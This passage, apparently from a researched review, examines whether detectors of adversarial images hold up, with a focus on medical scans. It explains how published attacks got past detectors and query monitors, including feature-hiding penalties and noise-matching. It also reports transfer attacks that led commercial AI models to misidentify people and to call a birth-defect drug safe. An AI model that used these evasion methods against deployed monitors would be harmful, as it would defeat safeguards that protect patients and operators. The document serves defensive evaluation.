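The attack then succeeded on every image when run against the retrained model itself, including its extra label. The average L2 distance from the original image rose by about 10%, from 2.05 without the detector to 2.26 with it.

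In the test of an attacker with partial knowledge, the defender trained on half of the training images, and the attacker trained a substitute model on the other half and attacked that. The altered images then fooled the defender's model 98% of the time, the same rate as without a detector, and their average distance from the originals rose only from 5.1 to 5.3. Attacking through a substitute more than doubled the distortion, but the detector added only 4%.

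The detector did badly on photographs, even against attackers who did not know about it. It had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of the attacks. Its designers had not claimed that it would work on photographs.

The other nine did little better. The table reports distortion as the average L2 distance and compares it with the distortion from an attack on the same task model without the detector.

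| What the detector does | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an "adversarial" label to the task model | Caught 98.5% on digits | Always succeeded on digits, 10% more distortion |
| Trains a separate network on the images | Caught 98% on digits | Always succeeded on digits, 13% more distortion |
| Trains a network on the task model's inner layers | Caught 81% on photographs, with 28% false alarms | Evaded it, 34% more distortion |
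| Looks for unusual patterns in the pixels | Worked on digits, found nothing on photographs | Evaded it by leaving those patterns alone |
| Lets the task model see only the main patterns in the pixels | Not reported | Less robust than an ordinary, better-designed network |
| Looks for unusual patterns in the inner layers | Caught 62% on digits, with 37% false alarms in its first stage | Not needed |
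| Compares a whole set of images with clean ones | Missed a set of 100 altered digits and one of 10,000 altered photographs | Not needed |
| Checks whether features are typical of the label | Worked on digits, failed on photographs | Evaded it on digits, 86% more distortion |
| Measures variation under dropout | Caught 75% on digits and 95% on photographs | 98% success, 80% more distortion on digits and about five times as much on photographs |
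| Blurs the image first | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks on digits | Evaded it, no extra distortion |

Carlini and Wagner found that five of the ten detectors added no robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Even against a strong attack by someone unaware of the detector, six did much worse than their designers believed. The detector designed by Metzen and colleagues, a network on the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of weak, quickly computed attacks but did worse against a stronger attack, even though the attacker still knew nothing about it.

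The detector that looks for unusual pixel patterns worked on digits because of a quirk of the MNIST images, whose edges are almost always black. Ordinary attacks leave faint marks on those edges, and the detector was in effect detecting those marks. An attacker who knows this can avoid changing the border, and photographs have no such border.

The dropout detector is the only one that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. The digits that got past it were so distorted that a person might begin to notice. Photographs also needed much more distortion than usual to get past it, but a viewer still couldn't tell them from the originals.

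### Thirteen defences that had passed an aware-attacker test

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no researchers who proposed a defence in 2017 tested it against an attacker who knew about it, but nearly all did by 2020. To check whether the newer tests could be trusted, they chose 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and settled on the list before they knew the results. They bypassed each defence or reduced its accuracy to far below what its designers had reported. They offered their results to the designers. One team never replied, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

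Eight of the 13 defenses try to classify altered inputs correctly and have no detector. Four are detectors: "The Odds Are Odd", "Temporal Dependency", "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" and "Asymmetrical Adversarial Training". The last, a classifier built from generative models, includes a detection step.

"The Odds Are Odd" adds random noise to an image and measures how far the task model's scores move. This test detects ordinary attacks. Those that make the smallest possible change stop just past the boundary between two labels, so a little noise moves the image back across it. The task model's unusually high confidence, compared with clean images, reveals attacks that push for the largest possible error. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both signs by choosing a clean image with a different label and altering the attacked image until its scores matched the clean image's. The published detection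 rate was 71% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Against this attack it was 17%, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector found none of the attacked images and the task model was always wrong.

An attack that matched the internal features of a clean image also defeated the generative classifier and its detection step on every CIFAR-10 photograph. The defence relied so heavily on randomness that it misclassified an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same digit repeatedly until it made a mistake.

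"Temporal Dependency" detects attacks on speech recognition. It compares a transcript of the first half of a recording with the first half of the full transcript. Its designers had tested it with an attack that took the detector into account and had almost the right form. That attack sometimes failed even with unlimited distortion, which made Tramèr and colleagues suspect a bug. Their own version always succeeded, and the median size of the largest change to the sound wave rose from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

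"Turning a Weakness into a Strength" combines two tests that are hard to pass together. The task model's answer must stay the same under random noise, but a standard attack must be able to change it within a few steps. An image far from the decision boundary passes the noise test but takes too many steps to change. The paper's own detector-aware attack added up four separate terms, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy all four. They instead made an altered image that the task model misread with high confidence, then moved it back towards the original until it passed both tests.

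"Asymmetrical Adversarial Training" came closest to withstanding attack. It has one detector for each label, trained on altered images, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold. Its designers had tested it with an attack that tried to satisfy the detectors for all the wrong labels, although an attacker needs to satisfy only the detector for the label that the task model returns. Targeting one wrong label at a time and keeping the best result cut the robust accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and of another from 55% to 37%, both at a 5% false alarm rate. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten fresh starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so these figures are probably close to the defense's true robustness. Adversarial training without any detector achieves more than 37%.

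The attacks used only well-known tools, and most were simpler than those the defenses' designers had tried. No single attack would have worked on all 13 defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test. A hospital that reads "tested against adaptive attacks" in a product description would need to know who designed the attacks and how hard they tried.

### Why pursuing two goals at once weakened earlier tests

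Most detector-aware attacks before 2021 minimised a weighted sum, L(x) + λ · g(x), where L measures how far the task model is from the attacker's label, g is the detector's suspicion score and λ is a fixed weight. Bryniarski and colleagues showed that this method often wastes the perturbation budget, a problem they call perturbation waste. If λ is too large, the search keeps lowering the suspicion score long after the detector has stopped flagging the image, while the task model still gives the right answer. If λ is too small, the search keeps raising the task model's confidence in the wrong answer while the detector still flags the image. The right weight varies between images and can change during a single search, so in the worst case no fixed value works.

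Their first remedy drops the sum, so that no step goes towards a goal the attack has already met. At each step, the attack works only on the detector if the task model already gives the attacker's label, and only on the task model if it doesn't.

That can still go round in circles, because the change that best fools the task model may be the one that most alarms the detector. Their second remedy removes the conflict from each step. Let a be the direction that helps most against the task model and b the direction that changes the detector's score fastest. The attack moves along

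a − (a·b / b·b) b

which is a without the part that lies along b. The result is at right angles to b, so a small step in that direction leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. When the attack works on the detector, a and b swap roles.

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The first plants hidden "honeypot" patterns in the task model that attacks tend to converge on. The second trains another network on the task model's internal activity. The third compares the task model with a slightly transformed copy. The fourth looks for disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels, a technique first used to find hidden messages in pictures. All the attacks were targeted. For the first three detectors, the table gives the better of the two remedies. The fourth detector was so slow that the researchers ran only the right-angle method against it.

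| Detector | Best attack in the original paper | Budget 0.01, 5% false alarms | Budget 8/255, 5% false alarms | Budget 8/255, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Inner activity | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Transformed twin | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

Most attacks got through even when the detectors were set to flag half of all clean images, a rate no hospital could use. For the neighbouring-pixels detector, Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original classifier with a small neural network and tested only the simpler of two published versions, so that row is weaker evidence than the other three. The attacks took a few minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and a few hours for ImageNet.

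Neither the right-angle method nor the simpler switching method is always better. Against the inner-activity detector at the smaller budget, the right-angle method succeeded 37% of the time and the switching method 83%. An evaluator who had tried only the right-angle method would have thought that detector much stronger than it is.

### Query monitors

In all these re-tests, the attacker had full access to the detector, and in most, the detector judged a single image. A query monitor instead looks for runs of similar queries. The monitor proposed in 2019 checked each user account separately, so an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts. Blacklight, a monitor from 2022, uses one store for all accounts. It rounds the pixel values, cuts each image into short stretches, and turns each stretch into a compact fingerprint. If too many fingerprints match those of an earlier query,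 it raises an alarm.

In 2023 another team published OARS, an attack that adapts to the monitor. It first probes the monitor to measure how much random noise makes two similar queries look unrelated, then adds that much noise to an ordinary attack. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested OARS against Blacklight on 20 ImageNet photographs. It succeeded on 35% of them with one underlying attack and 55% with another. The three researchers also evaded Blacklight with their own method, which changes just enough pixels to spoil the fingerprints and needs little probing.

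Their own monitor, published in June 2026, works in two phases. The first looks for similar queries, as Blacklight does, but rounds the pixels more coarsely and adds secret random choices that an attacker cannot easily reconstruct. The second examines the task model's confidence over each run of at least 15 similar queries. During an attack, each query builds on the answers to earlier ones, so the confidence drifts. Lee and colleagues expected no drift in harmless runs. The monitor raises an alarm only when it finds both similarity and drift.

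Lee and colleagues tested their new monitor with five attacks hidden among thousands of ordinary images and stills from fixed cameras. On ImageNet it caught 98% to 100% of the attack queries, with an average false alarm rate of 6% and a worst case of 9%. Blacklight with its standard settings caught 91% on average, with an average false alarm rate of 42%. On CIFAR-10 the new monitor caught every attack query with no false alarms. But Lee and colleagues define the false alarm rate in one place as the share of clean queries that were flagged and in another as the share of flagged queries that were clean, so the 6% is hard to compare with other figures. In a separate test with 100 runs of camera stills for each set of images, Blacklight flagged almost every run and the new monitor flagged none. A vehicle approaching a road sign might still trigger false alarms, because the task model's confidence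 would presumably rise from frame to frame without any attack.

Lee and colleagues write that OARS can succeed against their monitor only by adding so much noise that it defeats the purpose of the attack. The monitor did better than that in their tests, where no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. For one of the attacks, OARS used noise of up to about 14 brightness levels out of 256 on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet, roughly twice what it used against Blacklight, but this was still too little to escape detection.

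However, the test used only 20 photographs in each set, so a true success rate of 14% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. OARS also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, so that half of the experiment cannot show that the new monitor is better. Lee and colleagues aimed OARS only at the similarity phase. They did not test attacks that try to hide the drift in confidence instead, for example by making some queries that do not depend on earlier answers. Such attacks might avoid an alarm, since an alarm requires both phases. The monitor also does not address transfer attacks.

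### General-purpose detection in 2026

Transfer attacks are a practical threat to large commercial models that answer questions about images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures using only publicly available image models and a standard method, mostly with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They tested the pictures on commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, without knowing how those models worked. In one test, they altered photographs of ten public figures so that each would pass for one of the others. The four models that gave names failed to identify the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, and named the intended target in 22% to 54%. In another test, they used a larger budget of 32/255 to alter a photograph of an acne drug that causes birth defects, and five of six models said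 every time that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

An assessment of defences published in May 2026 concludes that none yet offers a satisfactory mix of scalability, guarantees and practical protection for large models, and that this is unlikely to change in the near future. Adversarial training scales poorly to these models and protects only against the kind of attack used in training. Mathematical guarantees usually cover only changes too small for a person to see.

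The researchers did not test a dedicated attack detector, but one of their observations suggests that a detector could have caught these images. When shown an original and its altered copy side by side, some models answered that the two showed different people. When asked which image had been altered, the same models picked the right one from the visible noise. However, the question told them that one image was altered, so the result does not measure false alarms, and the attackers did nothing to hide the noise beyond keeping it within the budget.

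Designers of new detectors for ordinary image classifiers now usually test them against an aware attacker. *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one task model to another, uses four aware attacks that range from one step to 100. *USAD* (2026), a statistical detector, uses an attack that maximises the task model's error minus the detection statistic. That objective has no adjustable weight between the two goals, so the attack could waste its budget in the way Bryniarski and colleagues described. Detectors for language-model inputs have the same problem, and *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) calls robustness to a strong aware attacker an open question.

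### Whether any detector has survived

The re-tests of 2017, 2020 and 2021 covered 18 detectors and one classifier with a detection step. None performed as well as its designers had reported, though the dropout detector and "Asymmetrical Adversarial Training" kept a meaningful part of their reported performance. The evidence for newer detectors, including the monitor by Lee and colleagues and the verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, comes from their designers' own tests, and no outside team appears to have published an attack on either of these two. The certified detectors described earlier have mathematically proven guarantees, but these cover only small changes to an image and come with many false alarms.

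The published record may somewhat understate how well detectors work, since a team that tries to break a detector and fails has less to publish. Tramèr and colleagues also warn that their results do not prove the underlying ideas worthless.

Defenders of detection argue that a detector can be useful without being unbreakable, because it makes attacks harder. The dropout detector, for example, made an attack with complete knowledge almost as hard as one through a substitute model, which Carlini and Wagner count as a success. Query monitors also make attacks harder. Without a monitor, the attacks that Lee and colleagues used need 20,000 to 35,000 queries to produce one adversarial example. Their monitor detected an attack after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The operator could then block the account or investigate, and the attacker would have to fall back on a substitute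 model, which takes suitable training data and a good deal of computing. Even then, according to Tramèr and colleagues, the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it used much larger distortions and a substitute trained on very similar data.

Much of this effort is required only of the first attacker, however. Carlini and Wagner, Tramèr and colleagues, and Bryniarski and colleagues all released their code, so later attackers can start from a working attack. An attacker can also try again. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues point out that a defence which stops 95% of attempts is little help if someone can prepare many variants and check them in private. If each variant had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 of them would give the attacker slightly better than even odds of at least one success. An attacker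 who can buy or download the same system can run those trials unobserved, but one who has to practise on the hospital's own system risks an alarm with every attempt.

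## Tests of attack detectors on medical images

The re-tests described so far attacked detectors that guard classifiers of digits, everyday photographs or speech. Medical images are more uniform, and early results suggested that detectors work far better on them.

### Easy to attack and easy to detect

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked three task models, one each for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes the image in many small steps and, after each one, brings the total change back within a set budget. With an L∞ budget of 1/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most one brightness level, accuracy fell to zero on the retinal photographs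 and X-rays and to 0.4% on the skin photographs.

Ma and colleagues report that attacks on everyday photographs often need a perturbation limit above 8/255. That figure is for targeted attacks, which are harder when there are many labels, so the comparison with medical images probably exaggerates the difference. Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons why medical images are easier to attack. The texture of tissue can spread a model's attention over wide areas where small changes matter. The usual networks were also designed to distinguish many kinds of object and are larger than a yes-or-no diagnosis requires, which makes their error rise steeply when the input changes slightly.

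The same attacks were easy to detect. Ma and colleagues trained several detectors on the task model's internal features for clean and attacked images. One used kernel density, which measures how close a new image's features are to those of clean images with the same label. Its AUC was above 99% for every attack and image type. Another, an ordinary classifier trained on the features, had an AUC above 98%, and after training on one kind of attack it detected the other kinds perfectly. On everyday photographs, comparable detectors often had an AUC below 80% against some of these attacks.

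Ma and colleagues think that attacks on medical images stand out because the model's internal representation of a scan is simple. This makes a disturbance easy to see, especially one that draws the model's attention away from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. They thought an attack concentrated on the diseased area might be harder to detect. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, have since built an attack that outlines the lesion automatically and changes only the pixels inside it. They designed it to be inconspicuous and to transfer to unknown models, but neither property guarantees that it evades a detector that uses the model's internal features.

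Even an AUC of 99% or more may not be enough for a hospital. In the earlier example with 10 attacked scans among 100,000, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be true. The largest test set that Ma and colleagues used for detection had 2,129 images. Even zero false alarms on that many clean images would show only that the rate was probably below about 1 in 700.

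### Smaller changes are harder to detect

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) compared five detectors on cancer images in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, using lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. With a budget of 0.004, again about one brightness level, PGD reduced the task models' accuracy from 75% to 26% on CT, from 76% to 24% on mammograms and from 92% to 8% on MRI. The reduced accuracies almost exactly match the models' original error rates, so the attack seems to have reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones.

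Joel and colleagues tested each detector on a set of images, half clean and half attacked, and report the share it sorted correctly, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector sorted all the CT scans and mammograms correctly and 90% of the MRI scans. The weakest reached 67% on mammograms. Detectors generally did worse when the attack made smaller changes. Against another multi-step attack on MRI scans, one detector's accuracy fell from 98% to 71% when the limit on the attack's changes was lowered from 0.008 to 0.004.

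Attacks with very small changes also fooled the task models less often, so missing them does less harm. But this trade-off applies to attackers who don't try to evade the detector. Like Ma and colleagues, Joel and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the task model but did not include the detector in the attack. Both studies therefore tested detectors against attackers who were unaware of them, and the detectors had been able to learn from similar attacks.

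Adversarial training sometimes protected the task model better than a detector did. On a set of MRI scans, half of them attacked, adding the best detector raised accuracy from 50% to 74%, while adversarial training without a detector raised it to 88%. On mammograms, accuracy was higher with the detector (76%) than with adversarial training (67%).

### Why ordinary attacks push features to extremes

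Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, asked why attacked scans are so easy to detect and whether an attacker could do anything about it. Part of their answer is a short calculation about the last layer of features before the diagnosis. Suppose the task model chooses between diagnoses 0 and 1, and the attacker wants it to answer 1. For each feature zᵢ,

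∂J/∂zᵢ = (1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

Here J is the error that the attacker tries to reduce, p₁ is the probability that the model currently assigns to diagnosis 1, and wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁ are the feature's weights for diagnoses 0 and 1. The sign never changes, because the weights are fixed and 1 − p₁ is always positive. At every step, the attacker therefore tries to raise the features that count more towards diagnosis 1 and lower those that count more towards diagnosis 0.

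For example, if wᵢ₁ exceeds wᵢ₀ by 0.2, the derivative is −0.198 when the model gives diagnosis 1 a probability of 1%, and −0.002 when the probability is 99%. The derivative shrinks but stays negative. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so it continues to take full-sized steps long after the diagnosis has changed. The features end up far outside the range that clean images produce, where a detector can easily spot them.

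The formula holds for any two-label classifier, including one for everyday photographs. With more than two labels, a feature is certain to keep the same direction only if it counts more towards the attacker's label than towards any other label, or less towards the attacker's label than towards any other. This may help explain why attacks are harder to detect in photographs with ten or more labels, although detectors also did very well on brain scans with four labels.

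Attacks can also shift a network's features further on medical images than on everyday photographs. In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) raised the average feature value as far as they could within a perturbation budget of 1/256. In a late layer, the average rose from 0.38 to 2.05 for eye photographs, but only from 0.19 to 0.26 for the everyday photographs in CIFAR-10. An attacker who can move features that far can also move them back to where they look normal to a detector.

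### An attack that keeps features typical

The 2023 attack adds a penalty to the ordinary objective. The attacker first runs clean images with the desired diagnosis through the task model, records their features at every layer, and describes each cluster of features by its centre and spread. During the attack, the penalty grows as the altered image's features move away from the centre of the most likely cluster at each layer. The attacker therefore searches for an image that gets the wrong diagnosis and has features typical of that diagnosis.

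Yao and colleagues tested the attack on 3,663 eye photographs, 5,863 chest X-rays and 1,486 brain CT volumes, with a perturbation limit of 1/256. The brain scans came from a partner hospital and showed bleeding from one of four causes. The researchers used most of the images to train the task models and detectors, which left about 220 eye photographs, 320 X-rays and 74 brain scans for the final test. The brain results are therefore the least precise.

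The tests covered six detectors. Three measure how typical the features are, using kernel density, Mahalanobis distance or local intrinsic dimensionality. Two are classifiers trained to separate clean from attacked features, one a support vector machine and the other a set of small neural networks. The last measures how much the model's answer varies under dropout. All the attacked images in the detectors' training data came from ordinary attacks.

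The table gives the results for PGD without and with the penalty, in per cent. The detection rates are for a false alarm rate of 10%, at which the hospital would send 10,000 of its 100,000 scans to a radiologist.

| Detector | Eye photographs: AUC | Detection rate | Chest X-rays: AUC | Detection rate | Brain CT: AUC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.4 → 73.4 | 98.6 → 13.2 | 100 → 82.3 | 100 → 50.5 | 100 → 61.5 | 100 → 23.1 |
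| Mahalanobis distance | 100 → 4.2 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.6 → 73.2 | 98.6 → 35.5 | 100 → 49.1 | 100 → 1.5 | 100 → 49.3 | 100 → 23.1 |
| Support vector machine | 99.8 → 23.1 | 99.5 → 0 | 100 → 5.8 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 75.5 | 100 → 51.5 |
| Small neural networks | 100 → 58.6 | 100 → 8.2 | 100 → 33.7 | 100 → 0 | not reported | not reported |
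| Variation under dropout | 61.9 → 35.9 | 9.1 → 0 | 49.2 → 26.2 | 22.7 → 0 | 100 → 43.7 | 100 → 1.5 |

No detector caught much more than half of the hidden attacks on any type of image, and many caught none. The attack still fooled the task model on 99.5% of eye photographs, 90.9% of X-rays and all the brain scans. The dropout detector was close to useless on eye photographs and X-rays even when the attacker didn't try to hide the attack.

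A hospital could run several detectors and flag a scan if any of them raises an alarm. For the eye photographs in the table, this would catch between 35.5% and 56.9% of the attacks, depending on how often the detectors flag the same images. The false alarm rate could also rise to as much as 60%.

The published tables contain a few mistakes. They give one support vector machine an AUC of 8.9% and a detection rate of 46.7% at a 10% false alarm rate, but that detection rate implies an AUC of at least 42%. A comparison with other attacks has the same row of numbers for two attacks on two different sets of images. Neither mistake affects the table above, and the pattern holds across four ordinary attacks and all three types of image.

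### What the attacker had to know

The attacker in these tests had the task model's parameters and training images but did not know which detector was in use. This attacker therefore knew less than an aware attacker does in the laboratory re-tests. The penalty is still well suited to detectors that look for unusual features, and it is almost the same quantity as the Mahalanobis detector's score. An attacker who only guesses that a hospital uses such a detector could use the same method.

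Knowing which detector is in use sometimes helps an attacker. Yao and colleagues also ran an attack designed against the kernel density detector, which reduced that detector's AUC on eye photographs to 52%, compared with 74% for their general penalty. The same attack left the Mahalanobis detector's AUC at 87%, whereas the general penalty reduced it to 6%. An attack designed against the local intrinsic dimensionality detector was less effective than the general penalty even against that detector, leaving its AUC at 93% compared with 78%.

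In another test, the attacker knew the design of the task model but not its parameters, and trained a substitute on the same training data. The budget was 4/256, four times as large as before. With the network design used in the table, the penalty lowered the AUC of the Mahalanobis detector on eye photographs from 100% to 9%, and that of kernel density from 99% to 78%. The drops on X-rays were much smaller, from 95% to 86% for Mahalanobis and from 93% to 89% for kernel density. But with a second network design, the AUC of the Mahalanobis detector on X-rays fell from 89% to 9%.

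In this test, hiding from the detector also made the attack fool the task model less often, by 9 to 15 percentage points depending on the images and the network. An attacker without the parameters may therefore still get past a detector, but less reliably. Keeping a hospital's training data private would make this harder still, because a substitute trained on other data would probably resemble the real model less.

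The comparison with everyday photographs largely reverses the early finding. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/256, the penalty lowered the AUC of the Mahalanobis detector only from 91% to 83%, and that of the small neural networks from 100% to 87%. On X-rays, with an eighth of that budget, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell from 100% to 0% and the networks' from 100% to 32%. Kernel density was an exception, as its AUC fell more on the photographs. A larger budget makes ordinary attacks easier to detect, as Joel and colleagues found, but it makes attacks that try to hide harder to detect, because the penalty has more room to bring the features back to normal.

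### Scans that look too normal

The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of zero on X-rays and brain scans, meaning that it rated every attacked image as more normal than every clean one. The penalty pulls an attacked image's features towards the centre of a cluster, while the features of real scans vary from patient to patient and usually lie some distance from that centre.

A hospital could use this in a two-sided test that flags the highest-scoring 5% and the lowest-scoring 5% of clean scans, instead of the highest-scoring 10%. On the X-rays and brain scans in the table, this would catch practically every hidden PGD attack with the same false alarm rate. The near-zero results therefore overstate how completely the attack removes the signal from that detector. The results for kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality are more worrying, because many of the attacked images scored in the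 middle of the clean range, where neither limit would catch them.

An attacker who knew about the lower limit could simply stop reducing the score once it reached a typical value. That should be easier than pushing the score to the extreme, although the attacker would have to keep it within the normal range at several layers at once. No published test on medical images appears to have tried a two-sided detector against such an attacker.

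Tests on everyday photographs give some indication of what might happen with medical scans. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which introduced the Mahalanobis detector, includes a test with "garbage" images generated to have the smallest possible Mahalanobis distance. The detector told them apart from CIFAR-10 photographs better than the alternatives did. Unlike an attacked scan, these images did not have to stay close to a real picture. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 caught every image from an attack that was not designed to evade it, and none after the attacker added the distance to the objective. That attack changes a picture heavily while keeping its label, so the result is only a rough guide to altered scans.

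The detector closest to a two-sided test is "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", which accepts only images that are neither too close to the boundary between two labels nor too far from it. Its designers wrote in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) that meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet. They did not call the detector impervious, and they acknowledged that it was slow and raised fairly many false alarms. In the 2020 re-tests, attackers found images that met both conditions.

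### A detector trained against aware attackers

Researchers can also train a detector on attacks designed to evade it. Yao, He and Zhou (2021) did this with eye photographs and chest X-rays in *Medical Aegis*. At each stage of training, an attacker with full knowledge altered images to look as clean as possible to the current detector, and the detector then learned to reject them. In principle, such a detector can also learn to reject images whose features are too typical.

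The detector uses both early and late layers of the task model, because attacks have much less freedom to change the early ones. Against an attacker who knew the detector's parameters, a version that used only one early layer had an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 42% for a version that used only a late layer.

The system also compresses every image as a JPEG before the task model sees it, which removes much of the fine detail that attacks rely on. Compression has no useful gradient, so the attacker used an approximation. When the system used compression and both early and late layers, the AUC was between 98.7% and 100% against attackers with full knowledge of the system, even with a budget of 16/256. Without compression, it was between 90% and 93%.

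These are the best results for any medical detector described here, but they call for caution. An ordinary attack, which ignores the detector and searches for the smallest change that alters the diagnosis, lowered the AUC on eye photographs to 92.3%. The supposedly stronger attack, with full knowledge, lowered it only to 98.7%. An attacker with full knowledge can also choose the ordinary attack, so 92.3% is the more relevant figure. Yao and colleagues suspect that the detector had adapted too closely to the attacks used in its training.

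The attack with full knowledge also combined its two goals in a sum with a fixed weight, a method that Bryniarski and colleagues showed can waste much of the perturbation budget. The detector's designers ran these tests themselves. The AUC might have been considerably lower if an outside team had applied the methods that broke earlier detectors.

Compression alone improved detection much less than the AUC suggests. When Yao and colleagues added it to the Mahalanobis detector, the AUC against one of the hidden attacks on eye photographs rose from 1.2% to 80.7%, but the detection rate at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from zero to 3.7%.

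### A noise test and an untested claim

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) still assumes that attackers are unaware of the detector. Its method adds a little random noise to a scan, measures how far the task model's answer moves, repeats this eight times and takes the median. Noise should barely change the answer for a clean scan, but it disrupts the precise pattern of an attack, so the answer moves back towards the original diagnosis. Across chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and eye photographs, three task models and four attacks, the method caught 94.8% of attacked images, with 3.0% false alarms.

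The set-up helped the detector in two ways. The attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, so the altered images lay just past the boundary between the two diagnoses, where a little noise easily pushes them back across it. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also discarded attacks that had failed to change the answer noticeably. Discarding them is reasonable if the aim is to catch harmful attacks, but it removes cases the detector would find difficult. In one X-ray test that kept them, the detection rate was 86.1%.

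The paper lists "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths, arguing that it is hard to make an attack that withstands noise, but it reports no attempt to make one. The history of a similar detector suggests that the claim is wrong. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) introduced a noise-based detector and reported a detection rate of 99% on CIFAR-10, with less than 1% false alarms, but Tramèr's team later defeated it.

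A few months later, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) described an attack on that detector. The attacker records how the scores for clean images change when noise is added, then crafts the altered image so that its scores change in the same way. This cut the detection rate to less than 2.2% at a 5% false alarm rate. Nobody appears to have tried this attack, or the one by Tramèr's team, on the 2026 method. That method uses only one number, the probability of disease, so an attacker presumably has less to imitate than with the ten scores of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

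### Forged scans

All the attacks in this section are meant to leave the medical content of an image unchanged. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) distinguishes them from other manipulations that may change what the scan shows, such as adding a tumour to a healthy scan or removing one from a diseased scan. It considers small perturbations the more likely threat because they are certain to look realistic.

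High detection rates for small perturbations do not carry over to forgeries. If a scan contains a convincing fake tumour and the task model reports a tumour, the answer fits the image. A detector that tests whether the features are typical of that answer may then find nothing wrong, and the forgery may also fool a radiologist.

In a related experiment in their 2023 study, Yao and colleagues inserted artificial lesions with random shapes and textures into clean images and used their penalty as a suspicion score. The AUC ranged from 85% for a single medium-sized lesion in an eye photograph to 99.7% for three large ones in an X-ray. The lesions were not designed to keep the score low, so the experiment does not test the score against a forger who knows about it.

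### From test images to a hospital

In these experiments, the attacker directly changes the task model's input values. Ma and colleagues first cropped their images to 224 by 224 pixels, and Yao and colleagues first resized theirs to 256 by 256. In a hospital, someone would have to alter the scan between the scanner and the model, perhaps in the image archive, and the product's software would then crop, resize and rescale it. An attack designed for the final image might not work after those steps. An attacker who knew the steps could include them in the search for an attack, as the *Medical Aegis* attacker did with compression.

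Saving an altered image to a file could undo some of the smallest attacks. Ma and colleagues reduced the task model's accuracy on X-rays to 0.6% with changes of at most 0.3 brightness levels. Saving the altered X-rays with 256 whole levels would round away every such change. Many hospital systems store more levels than that, so whether the attack still worked would depend on the file format.

Stronger processing removes more of an attack but often not all of it. In *Medical Aegis*, an attack with a budget of 4/256 could raise the average feature value in a late layer by 481% on eye photographs. Light JPEG compression reduced the possible increase to 199%, and stronger compression reduced it to 54%, even though the attacker took the compression into account. Shrinking the brain CT volumes to half their size in each direction also made the task model noticeably harder to fool. A hospital would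 have to check that such processing does not remove signs of disease or raise the detector's false alarm rate.

Clinicians are another safeguard that the experiments leave out. The perturbations are too small to see, so a radiologist reading an altered scan sees essentially the original, and Ma and colleagues expect very limited effects on diagnosis when medical experts are involved. This assumes that the radiologist examines the scan independently and is willing to overrule the AI, and none of the detector studies measured how often that happens. Joel and colleagues call for close supervision by clinicians, but a clinician is unlikely to notice the attack itself. They cite earlier work in which detectors were far better than human specialists at spotting altered X-rays and eye photographs.

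The protection is weaker where the AI works alone. Joel and colleagues write that regulators have already approved some imaging systems for diagnosis without a clinician's input. An attacker trying to support a false insurance claim, for example, might be more likely to succeed with such a system than with one that only advises a radiologist.

The experiments also used research models rather than regulated products. The teams took standard networks, most of them first trained on everyday photographs, and adapted them to medical images, many from public collections. Some of the models were not very accurate, and the lung CT model was wrong about a quarter of the time before any attack. A commercial product may use a different design, private training data and several models in sequence. An attacker without access to its parameters would have to build the attack on another model and rely on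 it transferring to the product. Even in the substitute-model test, the attacker had the right design and the same training data.

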